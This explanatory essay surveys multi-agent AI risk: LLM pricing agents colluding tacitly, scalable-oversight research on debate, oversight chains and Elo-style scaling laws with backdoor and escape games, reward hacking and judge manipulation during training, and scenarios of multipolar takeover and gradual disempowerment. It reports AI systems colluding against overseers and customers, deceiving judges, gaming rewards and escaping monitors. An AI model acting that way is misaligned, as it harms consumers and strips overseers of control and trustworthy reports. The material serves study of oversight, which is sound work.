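Economists and computer scientists have begun to test whether language models collude when they set prices or output for competing firms. The models usually aren't told to collude. The experiments compare their prices with a competitive benchmark, the price that results when each firm maximizes its own profit given what the others are doing. Economists call it tacit collusion when firms keep prices above this level without an explicit agreement.

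*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) reviews experiments by Fish and colleagues in which models reached such prices without anyone telling them to. Small changes in the wording of their instructions made a substantial difference. To test whether the models' written reasoning influenced what they did, Fish and colleagues inserted worries about a price war into a model's reasoning and reran the experiment from that point. The model then set significantly higher prices. Apparently, the models avoided cutting prices partly because they expected rivals to retaliate.

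Collusion also appears when firms choose how much to produce. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), a group of firms all run by GPT-4 kept average prices 12% to 32% above the benchmark. The increase came mostly from the leading firms reducing their output, and every firm benefited, though not equally. Such a result doesn't prove that the models intended to collude, but customers pay the higher price regardless of intent.

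Several experiments happen to test the conditions on Drexler's list. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) varied the number of firms, using models that gave great weight to future profits. Prices were 22% above the benchmark with two firms, 36% with three, 11% with four and 3% with five. Having four or five firms therefore kept prices lower than having two, but adding a third firm raised them. Diversity among the systems helped more than adding firms. When a language model competed with an older kind of program that learns by trial and error, the two did not reach stable collusion within 1,000 rounds, and prices stayed near the competitive level.

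Memory also affects whether AI systems collude. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) reports a pilot with five markets. In each, two firms run by GPT-6-Luna set prices for 30 rounds and kept notes. The competitive price was $1.47, and the monopoly price was $1.93. Firms counted as colluding once both had priced between about $1.70 and $2.32 in two rounds, which happened in three markets. In the other two, the firms charged more than the monopoly price.

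The experimenters then continued the three colluding markets for ten more rounds under each of several conditions. When both firms stayed, they remained in the collusive range in all 30 rounds. This fell to 9 of 30 when a fresh copy with no notes replaced one firm, and to 1 of 30 when fresh copies replaced both. Removing memory, as Drexler advises, therefore ended this particular pattern of cooperation, but it did not restore competition. The fresh firms began by charging more than the monopoly price, so customers gained nothing.

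Removing an agent's memory also leaves its instructions unchanged. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), an automatic process repeatedly refined pricing agents' instructions. The agents colluded more steadily with the refined instructions than without them, including in new markets with different patterns of demand. An agent that starts each task afresh could therefore still collude if its training or instructions had taught it how. Pierucci and colleagues found that a written ban had little effect on collusion, whereas fines reduced it considerably.

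Current AI agents have also cooperated outside markets. Törnberg and Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) describe a 2026 incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents cooperated even though they were meant to work separately. A developer that depends on Drexler's limits on communication has to test whether those limits hold.

### What stronger systems might change

The market experiments show that repeated contact and a profit to share are enough for AI systems to cooperate at the expense of others, even without a secret pact or superhuman intelligence. They also show that collusion is not inevitable, because changing the number or type of agents sometimes ended it.

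The pricing experiments are less informative about Yudkowsky's argument. Pricing agents meet repeatedly, so they can reward and punish each other, while the superintelligences he describes would keep a one-time agreement. The experimenters could see every price and calculate the competitive one, but people checking a superintelligent engineer's design would have no such benchmark. The pricing agents also could not gain control of their overseers.

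Diversity may stop preventing collusion as AI systems become more capable. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* reports that the language model and the trial-and-error program failed to collude because the program could not interpret the signals that the model sent through its prices. A more capable program might learn to read those signals, and the protection would then disappear even if the two systems still had very different designs. Conflicting goals would prevent collusion more reliably, but only if the systems had no common interest in escaping human control.

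Researchers could look for this change before it became dangerous. They could repeat the mixed-market experiment with each new generation of models to see whether different systems were getting better at cooperating. They could also plant flaws in proposals and reward critics for reporting them, while letting proposers offer the critics a larger reward for staying silent. It would be a warning if critics stayed silent more often with each generation. The value of that warning would depend on the models not recognising the test and on researchers having enough time between generations to act on the result.

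A fast local takeoff would make Drexler's conditions harder to meet. His plan needs several systems of comparable skill that differ in training and aims, and these are easiest to find when several developers have similarly capable models. If one developer gets far ahead, no outside system will match its strongest model. The developer can check that model with copies of itself, which share its blind spots and may cooperate with it, or with weaker systems, which may not understand its work. It could also train several different frontier models, but it would then have to divide its chips among them just when it had most reason to concentrate them on one.

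## Oversight when one system is far more capable than its overseers

Honest critics with no shared blind spots can still fail if the work is too difficult for them to judge. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) describes scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. In its experiments, people who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant did much better on hard questions than either the people or the assistant alone. This result is encouraging, but the assistant was not trying to mislead anyone.

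Two of the proposed methods use several agents. In a debate, two strong systems argue in front of a weaker judge. In a chain, a trusted system oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next.

### How debate is meant to work

The AI researcher Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and another colleague proposed debate in 2018. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's plans, gives the example of an AI that writes a contract several thousand pages long. A lawyer would need a very long time to check it all. But if a second AI points to a few lines and explains what is wrong with them, the lawyer can quickly decide whether the criticism is right.

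Suppose an AI's answer rests on ten claims, each of those on ten more, and so on for four levels. The bottom level then has 10,000 claims, far too many to check. In a debate, the opponent picks whichever of the first ten claims it thinks is false, the defender supports that claim with ten more, and the opponent picks again. After four challenges, the judge has to decide about only one claim. If the answer is wrong, a good enough opponent can always lead the judge to an error in the argument. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves a related result, that the judge of an idealised debate can decide correctly after inspecting very little of the transcript.

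Debate works only if lies are easier to refute than to defend, which isn't always true. A dishonest debater might break its argument into a hundred claims, one of them false, without either debater knowing which. The opponent can then only guess which claim to challenge, so a judge with time to check one claim will find the false one 1% of the time. In 2025, theorists proposed a version of debate that aims to reduce this problem. Debate also requires the debaters to oppose each other rather than collude against the judge.

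### Debate in experiments

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) had weak language models judge stronger ones on mathematics, coding, logic and other tasks. They compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for an answer and the judge questions it. Debate did better on every task when the consultant was equally likely to argue for the right or the wrong answer. But as Shah and colleagues note, when the judge could see the same information as the debaters, debate was not significantly better than asking the judge to answer without a debate.

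Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, investigated when debate helps. One model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker judge decided whether it was correct. Debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points compared with consultancy in three of five pairings of models, and made no difference in the other two.

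In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the two failures, the critic was no better than the judge, and judges tended to repeat its objections without checking them. The debating model could solve more problems than the judge in all five pairings, but debate succeeded only when the critic was also better at finding mistakes. A single critique provided nearly all the benefit, and further rebuttals added nothing measurable. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

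Human judges may respond differently from AI ones. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked 507 people about little-known developments in science and technology. They arranged for about half to start with a false belief about the topic. After the participants read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, the share who chose the right answer rose from 41% to 58%. Consultancy made no significant difference. A weighted vote combining several people's answers gave the best result, 65%.

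Results for AI judges were mixed. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that fall could be due to chance. Adding more AI judges did not significantly help. The human result is more favourable to debate, but 58% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two answers.

Very weak judges may find a debate between two more capable models hard to use. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested an alternative in which the two models work through their disagreement together, step by step. The weakest judges did 6.3% better on average with this method than with debate, but two stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. The method also lacks debate's main protection, which is that each side has a reason to expose the other.

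All these experiments tested models that had already been trained. Judging is harder during training, because a model rewarded for convincing the judge has many thousands of chances to find the judge's weaknesses. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with rewards from a weaker judge that stayed the same throughout. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems. The model being trained started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

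Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted, so its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic that trained alongside it and argued against each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the correct answers determined the rewards. The critic raised peak accuracy only slightly, but the lasting accuracy is valuable because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

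The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials it won almost every debate by writing very long arguments, until the researchers set a word limit. They think debate training will usually lead to this kind of manipulation unless developers restrict the debaters. A weaker judge became unreliable faster, although letting the solver reply to the critic made up for much of this. It isn't yet known whether debate training works as well on questions without a definite answer, where a judge may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from persuasive nonsense.

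### Rating overseers and the systems they oversee

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* by Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) is the most systematic attempt to measure how oversight changes with the capability gap. It treats oversight as a contest between an overseer and a system that tries to defeat it, and rates both with the Elo system from chess. A player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to win ten times for every loss.

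Each model received three ratings. Its general rating came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two models and vote for the better one. The other two came from playing each game as the overseer and as the opponent. Engels and colleagues then fitted lines relating skill in each role to general ability, and used them to predict how often oversight would succeed across a gap of 400 points. The predictions allow for a chain of overseers whenever that would help.

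| Game | The overseer's task | Predicted success at a gap of 400 | How skill changed with general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must identify one hidden enemy | 13.5% | Overseers improved faster |
| Debate | A judge must choose the true side | 51.7% | Judges improved, but debaters stayed about the same |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer must notice a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% | Opponents improved faster |
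| Wargames | A monitor must stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% | Monitors improved, but the escaping AI stayed about the same |

The much higher figure for debate is hard to compare with the others, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time, while a player who acted at random in the other games would almost never win. The predicted rates fall further as the capability gap widens, although the rate for debate can't fall far below 50%.

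Oversight succeeds least often in Wargames, even though monitors improved with general ability and their opponents did not. An overseer's starting level matters as well as its rate of improvement, because one that starts far behind may need to become much more capable before it wins often. Backdoor Code favoured reviewers when both sides were weak, but their advantage shrank as the models improved. More capable models produced more backdoored programs that worked as intended, though each was no harder to detect.

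In some games, extra ability stops helping beyond a certain point. Two players who have mastered noughts and crosses will always draw, even if one is much cleverer. Engels and colleagues saw this levelling off in a simple counting game with a known winning strategy. A growing gap in general ability would matter much less if developers could give a dangerous system only tasks where extra ability soon stopped helping. But these four games, like most useful work, are much more complex than the counting game.

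### When a chain is better than a single step

The rating formula shows when a chain is worth using. Let *D* be the gap in general ability between the overseer and the system it oversees. Let *a* be the overseer's built-in advantage, meaning how many points ahead it would be in the game if both had the same general ability. If skill in both roles rises point for point with general ability, the overseer's chance of success is

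1 / (1 + 10^((*D* − *a*)/400)).

Suppose the overseer has no built-in advantage and the gap is 400 points. Its chance of success is 1/(1 + 10), or 9%. With one intermediate system halfway up, each step covers 200 points and succeeds 24% of the time. Both steps must succeed, so the chain works 6% of the time. If each overseer instead has a built-in advantage of 400 points, direct oversight succeeds 50% of the time, each step of the chain succeeds 76% of the time, and the whole chain succeeds 58% of the time.

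Adding a step doesn't change the total gap, but the overseer's advantage counts again at each step. In the second example, the two steps divide a gap of 400 points between them, while each has the full advantage of 400. But the whole chain fails if any step fails. If the task doesn't favour the overseer, an extra step only adds another chance of failure. If the task favours the system being overseen, that system's advantage counts at each step, and the chain does even worse.

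An extra step isn't always worthwhile, even on a favourable task, and too many steps do harm. By this formula, two equal steps beat one only if the gap is above about 277 points when the advantage is 400, or about 528 points when the advantage is 100.

| Number of equal steps | No advantage, gap of 400 | Advantage of 400, gap of 400 | Advantage of 400, gap of 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 50% | 9% |
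| 2 | 6% | 58% | 25% |
| 4 | 2% | 52% | 33% |
| 8 | 0.1% | 37% | 27% |

The best chain for the larger gap still fails two times in three. For comparison, American regulators want the risk of core damage at a nuclear reactor to be below 1 in 10,000 a year. A single overseer would need a built-in advantage of 2,000 points to fail only once in 10,000 attempts at a gap of 400 points.

In the games, the advantage changes as models improve. Where overseers gain skill faster, as in Mafia, later steps of the chain are more favourable, and Engels and colleagues find that the best number of steps rises with the gap. In Backdoor Code, two steps are best for a middle range of gaps. Beyond that range, the reviewer has lost its advantage and one step is best again.

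Experiments in which each model teaches the next also suggest that short steps help only under certain conditions. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) started with a very small model that suggested moves for chess puzzles. A filter kept the suggestions most likely to be correct, a larger model trained on them, and that model taught the next. The largest model solved 48.2% of the test puzzles when taught through this chain, compared with 44.1% when it learned directly from the smallest. Without the filter, the chain raised the score only from 38.1% to 39.1%. The filter needed some puzzles with known answers, which people still had to supply. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) similarly found that a weak model's guidance helped a strong one more when their sizes were closer.

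The teachers in these experiments were sometimes wrong but had no reason to deceive their students. A chain of teachers and students that passes on chess skill well might still pass on a hidden fault in a model's aims.

Oversight also depends on what each overseer can see. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) proves that in a stack of judges where each sees only what the previous one passes on, later judges never have more information than earlier ones. This proof doesn't rule out the chains that Engels and colleagues describe, because in those chains each overseer deals directly with the next system.

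### How far the game results extend

The success rates above are extrapolations. The fourteen models in the study had general ratings from 1,103 to 1,377, a range of 274 points, so the figures for a gap of 400 assume that the fitted lines continue straight beyond the data. The experiments took place in early 2025, mostly with models from 2023 and 2024, and all of the models are much weaker than today's.

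Engels and colleagues tested only single steps. They calculated the results for chains by multiplying the steps' chances of success, which assumes that failures are independent. If an overseer in a real chain wrongly approved a deceptive system, that system would become the next overseer, and every later step would be in doubt. Dependence between steps could also help if a later check exposed an earlier mistake.

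The models deceived their overseers because the researchers told them to, which may differ from deception learned in training. The hidden faults were simpler than those in real attacks. In Wargames, another language model decided whether an escape succeeded, but a system that can describe an escape convincingly may be unable to carry one out. Chatbot Arena ratings partly reflect what people like in an answer, so they measure ability imperfectly.

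Shah and colleagues explain why better experiments are hard to design. Researchers can hide information from a judge, but this does not weaken its reasoning, and a superhuman system would also reason better than its judge and be more persuasive. Researchers can instead use a weak model as the judge, but it may reason too badly to stand in for a person. People and AI judges responded differently in Carro and colleagues' experiment, which suggests that the choice of judge can change the result.

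The percentages are therefore weak evidence about the chance of controlling a superintelligence. The reasoning about chains is more general, because a chain needs a task that favours the overseer at each step, whatever the exact numbers. Developers could measure whether their own tasks do, but they would have to repeat the measurement as models improved, because an advantage like the reviewer's in Backdoor Code can disappear.

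### Having an overseer ready in time

A chain also needs a trusted system at each step. In the usual version, which Shah and colleagues call "bootstrapping", the previous generation of AI, already aligned, judges the new one. Their plan allows for very fast progress in calendar time, but it assumes that capability won't jump far ahead when computing power and research effort increase gradually. In the example, the chance of success falls from 33% to 9% if a jump removes the three intermediate systems from a four-step chain across 800 points.

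Fast but smooth progress can also remove steps, because establishing that a system deserves trust takes time. If this takes two months and the developer keeps improving its leading system meanwhile, the newest trusted overseer is always two months behind. If the overseer has a built-in advantage of 400 points, its chance of success depends on the pace of improvement.

| Points gained per month | Gap after two months | Chance of successful oversight |
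|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 85% |
| 200 | 400 | 50% |
| 400 | 800 | 9% |

A developer could keep the steps short by waiting for each check to finish, but it would lose time to any rival that didn't wait. AI systems could also speed up the checking, provided people had reason to trust the results.

The capability gap can even open within a single training run, as in Kenton and colleagues' experiment, where the judge stayed the same while the model it was judging overtook it. Critics that did not train alongside the model were no better than no critic, so at least part of the oversight had to improve as fast as the system it was checking.

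More frequent generations also mean more chances to fail. Engels and colleagues describe the risk with a half-life, the time it takes for the chance that people are still in control to fall to 50%. If each new generation has a 10% chance of escaping control permanently, the half-life is about six and a half generations. That is six and a half years if a generation takes a year, or six and a half months if it takes a month.

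*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) uses the term "oversight gap" for the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation could narrow this gap by providing more and better monitoring tools, or widen it by producing more work to check. Companies might also have the means to check the work but decide not to because of the cost. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading laboratory using scalable oversight methods such as debate in production. It also reports no known research on how people could oversee the huge volume of code and experiments that automated research would produce.

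After a local takeoff, only the leading developer would have the intermediate systems that a chain needs. In the example with a gap of 800 points, the leader could use four steps and succeed 33% of the time, while a regulator with only the weakest overseer would succeed 9% of the time. The leader could lend the regulator its intermediate systems, but the regulator would have to take the leader's word that they were trustworthy or check each one before using it.

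## How alignment can fail when no system leads

In a distributed takeoff, several developers would have systems of similar strength, so a regulator could use one developer's system to check another's instead of relying on a leader's word. Decentralised methods may still not be enough, because they mostly stop one party from overpowering the others and may do little about a harm that all the parties cause together.

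### The Production Web

In March 2021 Critch published *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, which contains several stories in which humanity dies out although no single person, company or AI system is the cause.

In the main story, called the Production Web, several software companies sell management assistants that read a firm's accounts and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the assistant can direct their staff without them. Firms that allow this close deals faster and others start to fall behind, so automation spreads through nearly every industry and replaces even some chief executives.

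The most automated firms trade increasingly with one another. Firms in materials, property, construction and utilities join with new manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything, until the group needs nothing from outside. One firm develops an engineering assistant, which also improves the management assistant. Within a few years, most of the firms have replaced all their workers, with generous severance pay, and people everywhere enjoy plentiful, very cheap goods.

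Human-run banks are too slow for these firms, so the firms switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the records they would need for an audit. Company directors can't tell whether their firms still serve people or only keep them content. Competition law doesn't help, because it requires harm to consumers, and consumers are doing very well. By the time people agree that the firms' aims conflict with human survival, the factories are too well defended to shut down, and people depend on them. The firms keep producing until they have used up or ruined resources that people need but machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

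Critch then changes the details to show that they matter little. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, the banks automate and keep up, and governments demand regular reports from the firms. Countries with looser rules then attract the firms and boom, while stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance.

Critch calls this pattern a robust agent-agnostic process. It is robust because it resumes after a disturbance, and agent-agnostic because it doesn't matter who carries out each step. A group walking to a restaurant is an example. Anyone can walk in front, and if one person wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. It may be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one member. Critch likewise thinks that aligning or shutting down one company's AI would not stop the Production Web, but that reducing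 the pressure to compete might.

The process can also run quickly. In the fastest version, software agents that trade in a new digital currency have deals with almost every major company by day 150, and early in the second year three of them start covering the Earth with factories. They divide the planet into sectors to avoid a war, which maintains the balance of power between them but does not prevent people from dying.

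### Whether alignment or governance is at fault

In the discussion that followed, Christiano asked why any of these firms would behave this way if its AI served its owners. He argued that competition explains why firms produce and reinvest a great deal, but not why shareholders stop receiving the proceeds. An aligned AI executive would tell the board where events were heading and ask for help preventing that outcome. If oxygen ran short, aligned systems would work as hard to secure it as to secure electricity. Christiano concluded that the systems in the story were badly misaligned with their owners, and that the story was dangerous only insofar as they were misaligned.

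Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree. At first, an AI executive might follow its board's wishes closely and meet the board often to correct any errors. But the meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to hold fewer. When the AI warns that its decisions will drift from what the board wants, the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they fail to reach an agreement, and competition law may make one harder to reach. Meanwhile, small errors add up, since a system that gets 99.99% of its decisions right still makes about a hundred mistakes in a million.

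Christiano was not persuaded. He considered an AI that keeps its board content while drifting further from what the board really wants to be a standard example of the misalignment that researchers are trying to prevent. Another participant pointed out that companies already fail their shareholders in a similar way, for example when a firm raises its share price by poisoning the town where its shareholders live.

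Carl Shulman doubted that governments would allow the story to happen. In 2021 the United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced over $40 trillion of a world output of roughly $130 trillion, and China produced over $14 trillion. A handful of powers could therefore force a slowdown and stay ahead of smaller countries, even at great economic cost. They have regulated companies and invaded small countries for much less serious reasons than extinction. With honest AI advisers, their leaders would know that they would die along with everyone else. Shulman accepted that America and China might knowingly take enormous risks even then, but thought they probably wouldn't. Critch put the chance that two or more cultures would gradually give up control until humanity died out this century at 10% or more, and the chance of a single power taking over the world at about 3% at most.

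They also disagreed about how much it costs a firm to look after people. Critch accepted that supporting humanity would cost a rich automated economy very little in the long run, but worried about the early competition, when the main disadvantage is delay. If firms that wait for human approval grow by 2% a month, the rest grow by 3%, and each group starts with half the market, the careful firms still have 36% after five years. If the rates are 20% and 30% a month instead, they have less than 1%. A rule that made every firm wait would remove the disadvantage, so Critch wanted more research on how companies and countries could agree on such rules. A third participant replied that people with well-aligned AI could ask it to design those agreements for them.

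### Evidence that would separate the two diagnoses

Both diagnoses can explain the same disaster, but the AI systems' behaviour beforehand could show which is correct. If Christiano is right, systems in a market that is going wrong will keep quiet about harm they foresee, or carry on after their owners object. If Critch is right, the systems will give clear warnings, and their owners will overrule them because rivals won't wait. The internal records of highly automated companies could show which happens more often.

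Researchers could test this more directly by giving the same agents the same instructions in three settings: alone, among rivals, and among rivals who must all pause for human review. Harm that appears when an agent works alone would suggest poor alignment. If harm appears only among rivals and disappears when they all have to pause, competition would be the more likely cause.

The researchers would also have to measure how much work a review takes as the agents improve. If a small team can always finish one in a couple of days, companies that skip reviews are probably giving in to competition. If a review eventually takes as much work as the original training, even a company with no rivals would struggle to do it, and better alignment methods would matter more than better rules.

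Existing experiments don't settle the question. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites several in which groups of agents behaved worse than one would expect from their members. In one, Shen and colleagues used models trained to follow the written principles Anthropic gives Claude. Organisations of these models did better than single models on business goals but worse on ethical criteria. Großmann concedes that none of the studies shows that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. Christiano could therefore blame these results on flaws the models already had.

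Großmann argues more broadly that alignment fails at three levels. People's values conflict and change, partly under the influence of AI, so they provide no fixed target. Even with a fixed target, nobody can guarantee that a complex system will meet it in every situation, and for sufficiently general systems no procedure can determine in all cases whether they will. Finally, agents that each meet their targets can still cause harm together, so developers would also have to establish alignment for the group and for its dealings with human institutions.

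The impossibility results concern the worst case, however, and approximate alignment may be good enough in practice. Großmann replies that rare failures accumulate. If AI systems take a billion actions a day and one in a million goes wrong, there are a thousand failures a day. Whether a society can tolerate that depends on whether others can notice and repair the failures. Decentralised methods are meant to make this possible, but they help much less when copies of one model fail together.

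Großmann also warns against calling a system misaligned just because its actions turned out badly. Unless the target is fixed beforehand, any failure can be explained as misalignment. By that standard, an AI executive that foresaw the loss of the oxygen supply and told nobody was misaligned if its owners had wanted to hear about such dangers. An executive that contributed to a collapse nobody could have predicted was not misaligned, and only better institutions could have helped.

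### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

The Production Web is one of several kinds of failure. Hammond and colleagues distinguish three, based on the AI systems' goals and whether people want the systems to cooperate. Miscoordination happens when systems with the same goal fail to work together. Conflict happens when systems with partly different goals end up with a worse result than one they could all have reached. Collusion happens when systems cooperate in ways people don't want.

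To demonstrate miscoordination, Hammond and colleagues trained one model on American driving rules, under which drivers move right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they move left. Together the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

In a test of conflict, Piatti and colleagues had 15 language models manage shared fishing grounds, pastures and pollution limits. Even the best models used up the resource in almost half the runs. Rivera and colleagues had each of five models play the governments of eight countries in a war game, and all five escalated in some way, even from a neutral start. Evidence of collusion comes from real markets as well as experiments with pricing agents. After German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms, margins rose by 28% where two stations competed.

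Miscoordination should become rarer as AI systems get better at communicating. Conflict and collusion may get worse, because they come from the systems' incentives rather than a lack of skill. All these experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, so the failure rates are a poor guide to current systems.

Hammond and colleagues also list seven risk factors that can lead to any of the three failures. Five look especially sensitive to a rapid gain in capability, though Hammond and colleagues don't rank the factors by this sensitivity.

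| Risk factor | How a rapid gain could make it worse | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Selection pressures: competition favours some traits over others | Developers replace agents more often, so ruthless traits can spread sooner | When agents inherited successful strategies from earlier ones, Claude agents kept cooperating 80–90% of the time, while GPT-4 agents began at about 70% and declined |
| Destabilising dynamics: agents react to one another in a loop | The loop runs too fast for people to step in | In the war game by Rivera and colleagues, arms races began quickly; in 2010 US shares lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes, and trading algorithms contributed |
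| Commitment and trust: agents bind themselves to promises or threats | A threat can stay in force after the situation has changed | In the shared-resource test, agents had to trust one another to hold back, and often used the resource up; in 2003 an automated US missile defence system shot down a British plane when its operators, who had a minute to override it, trusted its judgement |
| Emergent agency: a group acquires goals or abilities that no member has | The group can change between one safety test and the next | No known example with advanced agents as of early 2025 |
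| Multi-agent security: agents combine to get around safeguards | Each new skill adds to what the other agents can do | A capable model with safeguards and a weaker one without them produced vulnerable code 43% of the time together, and less than 3% of the time separately |

The remaining factors, network effects and unequal information, can also do damage at ordinary speeds. When one model repeatedly rewrote news articles, the share of factual questions it could answer from the text fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth version.

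Exchanges can halt trading during a crash, as they did in 2010. Nobody has the authority to halt a war between major powers.

### Whether a balance of power would last

Critch's shortest story is about such a war. Two countries each build an AI that monitors the other's weapons and retaliates with everything it has if it detects an attack. Then one of the systems malfunctions. Having people make the final decision doesn't help if they are ordered to retaliate whenever the system reports an attack. More reliable detectors would make the accident less likely, but each country would still be threatening the other with annihilation.

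Alignment researchers have also debated a deliberate first strike, which could happen even if every AI obeyed its owner. Suppose takeoff is fairly slow and the first AI capable of improving itself is too weak to stop others from building their own. To stop them, it would have to sabotage rival projects and then monitor the whole world, which could provoke a nuclear war, so its owners might not dare to try. The number of such AIs therefore grows, and eventually one owner tells an AI to hide, build its own factories, improve itself and take over. If whoever attacks first wins, every owner has a reason to attack before the others do, much as in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

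One objection to this argument is that if a first strike can defeat everyone, the owner of the first AI capable of it could have launched one to prevent any rivals. If that AI was too weak, later attacks might fail too. Defenders of the argument reply that a feasible attack might kill so many people that a decent owner would put it off, leaving the decision to someone worse. A later attacker would also have a stronger AI, but so would its victims.

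Nuclear deterrence is the main reason for hope. Nine states have nuclear weapons and have so far avoided a nuclear war. One participant in the debate suggested that more armed parties might even strengthen deterrence, because all the others would oppose an aggressor.

Deterrence works only if each party thinks that a first strike would probably fail and that its rivals think so too. Suppose an owner values continued peace 80% as much as total victory and would lose everything in a failed attack. If it trusts its rivals not to strike, it attacks only when its chance of success is above 80%. But if it believes there is a 40% chance that a rival will strike first and win, the expected value of waiting falls to 48% of the value of victory, and it will attack even with a 50% chance of success.

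Nuclear powers keep the chance of a successful first strike low by hiding some missiles in submarines, which would survive to retaliate. They can also usually tell where a missile came from. But if an AI secretly attacked through computer networks, its victims might not know whom to punish. A fast gain in capability could also raise one AI owner's chance of a successful first strike from 30% to 90% before the others noticed.

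More owners also means more potential attackers. If each of nine owners has an independent 1% chance of attacking in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 9%. With a hundred owners it rises to about 63%. Fear of retaliation by so many others could bring it back down to 9%, but only if it made each owner about eleven times less likely to attack. A few governments with similar AIs might keep the peace for some time, but a world in which anyone could own such an AI looks much less stable. Honest AI advisers would help by warning their owners against attacks that would end in disaster for everyone, but they would also tell an owner when an attack was likely to work.

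### Losing influence without a fight

People could also lose power without a war or an attack. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because they need people. Citizens influence them openly by voting and choosing what to buy, but human work also gives people influence, even where nobody votes. About 60% of American GDP goes to workers, whose spending then shapes what companies produce. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and even a dictator needs police who will follow orders. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. AI that replaced workers, officials and soldiers could make every state similarly independent of its citizens, without a sudden jump in capability or any plot by the AI systems.

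Kulveit and colleagues don't expect the economy, the state and culture to keep one another in check. If people lost their wages, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. But citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Companies that grew rich from AI could meanwhile spend money to influence laws and public opinion in favour of more automation. People might remain comfortable while deciding less and less, and low crime and rapid growth could hide the change. In a worse case, AI systems would outbid people for land and energy until many people couldn't afford necessities.

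Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account contains only feedback that makes matters worse. People interpret what is happening to them, organise and resist, and they often act on what they expect rather than what has already happened. Just as a sound bank can fail because its customers believe it will, the expectation of powerful AI could cause a major social conflict before the technology arrives. Jedlička calls such a break a social singularity and thinks it could divert or reverse the trends that Kulveit and colleagues extrapolate.

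This is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth, but a weaker reason to expect people to win. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state with advanced AI could predict unrest and stop it early, and that companies and countries that held back would lose ground to those that didn't. Christiano's reply to Critch also applies here, because an AI that really served its user would point out that the user was losing influence and help to organise a response. This help would be most useful while the economy still needed workers who could strike and the army still needed soldiers who could refuse orders.

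How long that period lasts depends on the speed of takeoff. If the share of income going to American workers fell from 60% to 30% at two percentage points a year, the fall would take fifteen years, and voters could respond in three or four presidential elections. At two points a month, it would take fifteen months, and there might not be an election in that time.

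## Proposals to keep capability from concentrating

Companies and governments partly control how much time voters, courts and rival developers will have to respond. They can help trailing developers catch up, slow the leading one down, or make a lead harder to hide. Some people would rather concentrate capability in one project or alliance because they think a race between several is more dangerous.

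| Proposal | Main effect | Who has to act | New danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Strengthens followers | Any developer willing to release a good model | Attackers get the same model, and nobody can recall it |
| Defensive technology | Makes a lead less useful for attack | Funders, and everyone who must install the defences | Some defensive tools also work for attack |
| Waiting periods | Slow growth, and may shorten the lead | Every frontier developer | Regulators gain power over who competes, and developers outside the rules may overtake |
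| Embedded assessors | Reveal a hidden lead | Developers who let them in | A few outsiders hold everyone's secrets |
| One project or alliance | Lengthens the lead | Governments, and the companies they merge or exclude | Whoever controls the project could rule everyone else |
| Deterrence between states | Discourages a bid for dominance | Rival states | Sabotage could escalate into war |

### Open weights

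A developer that publishes a model's weights helps every follower at once and needs nobody's agreement. No company or government can later take the model away from those followers. The AI Daily Brief reports that almost every major technology company signed a letter in July 2026 urging the Trump administration to protect open-source AI. The programmer Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that it never advocated a ban on open-weight models, though it wants a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, which means training one model on another's answers.

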